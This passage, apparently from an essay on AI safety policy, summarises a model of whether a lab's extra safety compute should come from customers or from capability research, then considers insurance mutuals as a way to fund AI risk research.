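A lab that must do more safety research has to take the computing power from its other work. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Its model assumes the same 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as Gan's model of a race, but includes only one lab. The lab initially uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers.

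A regulator wants to reduce the risk while limiting how much customers lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If all the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, the results are:

| Safety's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
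| Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% |

Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning makes every later stage safer. Customers also lose less, since the lab then has weaker models and less computing power to offer them. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent at the start, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

Taking the computing power from capability research reduces the danger by about 25 percent more per unit moved, because it gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But customers also wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that the lab could give them after finishing its capability research.

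Who should give up computing power depends on how much customers gain when capability research ends. Gan finds that capability research should give some up if customers would afterwards receive less than 63.5 percent of the total. If customers could use all the computing power this freed, their share would rise to 95 percent. Delaying that gain would hurt them a lot, so they would lose less by giving up some service now. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should contribute too.

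In the main case, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. When the limit on lost services is above about 30 percent, taking additional computing power from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything freed by cutting that research. This is because customers have so little left by then that losing more would hurt them badly.

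The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests capability research should get a smaller share, but the 73 percent includes computing power for free users and internal work, so the share for research could be below 64 percent.

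These percentages come from a scenario, and the threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers. The model has no prices, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the lab's shareholders would bear. Small businesses that rely on a lab's models could lose service or pay more. A small developer would be unaffected if the rule covered only the most advanced labs.

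A lab that wants to beat its rivals has a reason to take computing power from customers first and protect its capability research. A regulator that wanted the computing power to come from capability research first would have to limit that research directly, as well as set a minimum for safety.

### Insurance mutuals

Companies could also share research costs through an insurance mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If the four competitors in Trout's example belonged to one, it could fund the project that costs 60 by adding 15 to each company's premiums, and the project would save each company 30. The mutual also has a direct reason to choose research that prevents accidents, because it pays the claims.

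Small firms would benefit from the mutual if premiums depended on sales or risk, since they would get the same research as the largest members for much less money. They might do badly if large incumbents controlled it and set conditions that only large firms could afford to meet. Membership would probably have to be compulsory, or each company would be tempted to stay out and use the results for free.

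The premiums would be hard to set, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This could give both governments and insurers better estimates of what prevention is worth.

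Even a mutual insurer that priced its coverage well would fund too little research on the worst outcomes, because it has a financial reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it might have to pay. If an AI system caused $5 trillion of damage and the insurer had $50 billion, it would lose no more than it would in a disaster a hundredth of the size. If everyone died, there would be no claims, so research to prevent that would still need money from taxpayers, philanthropists or developers who were required to pay.
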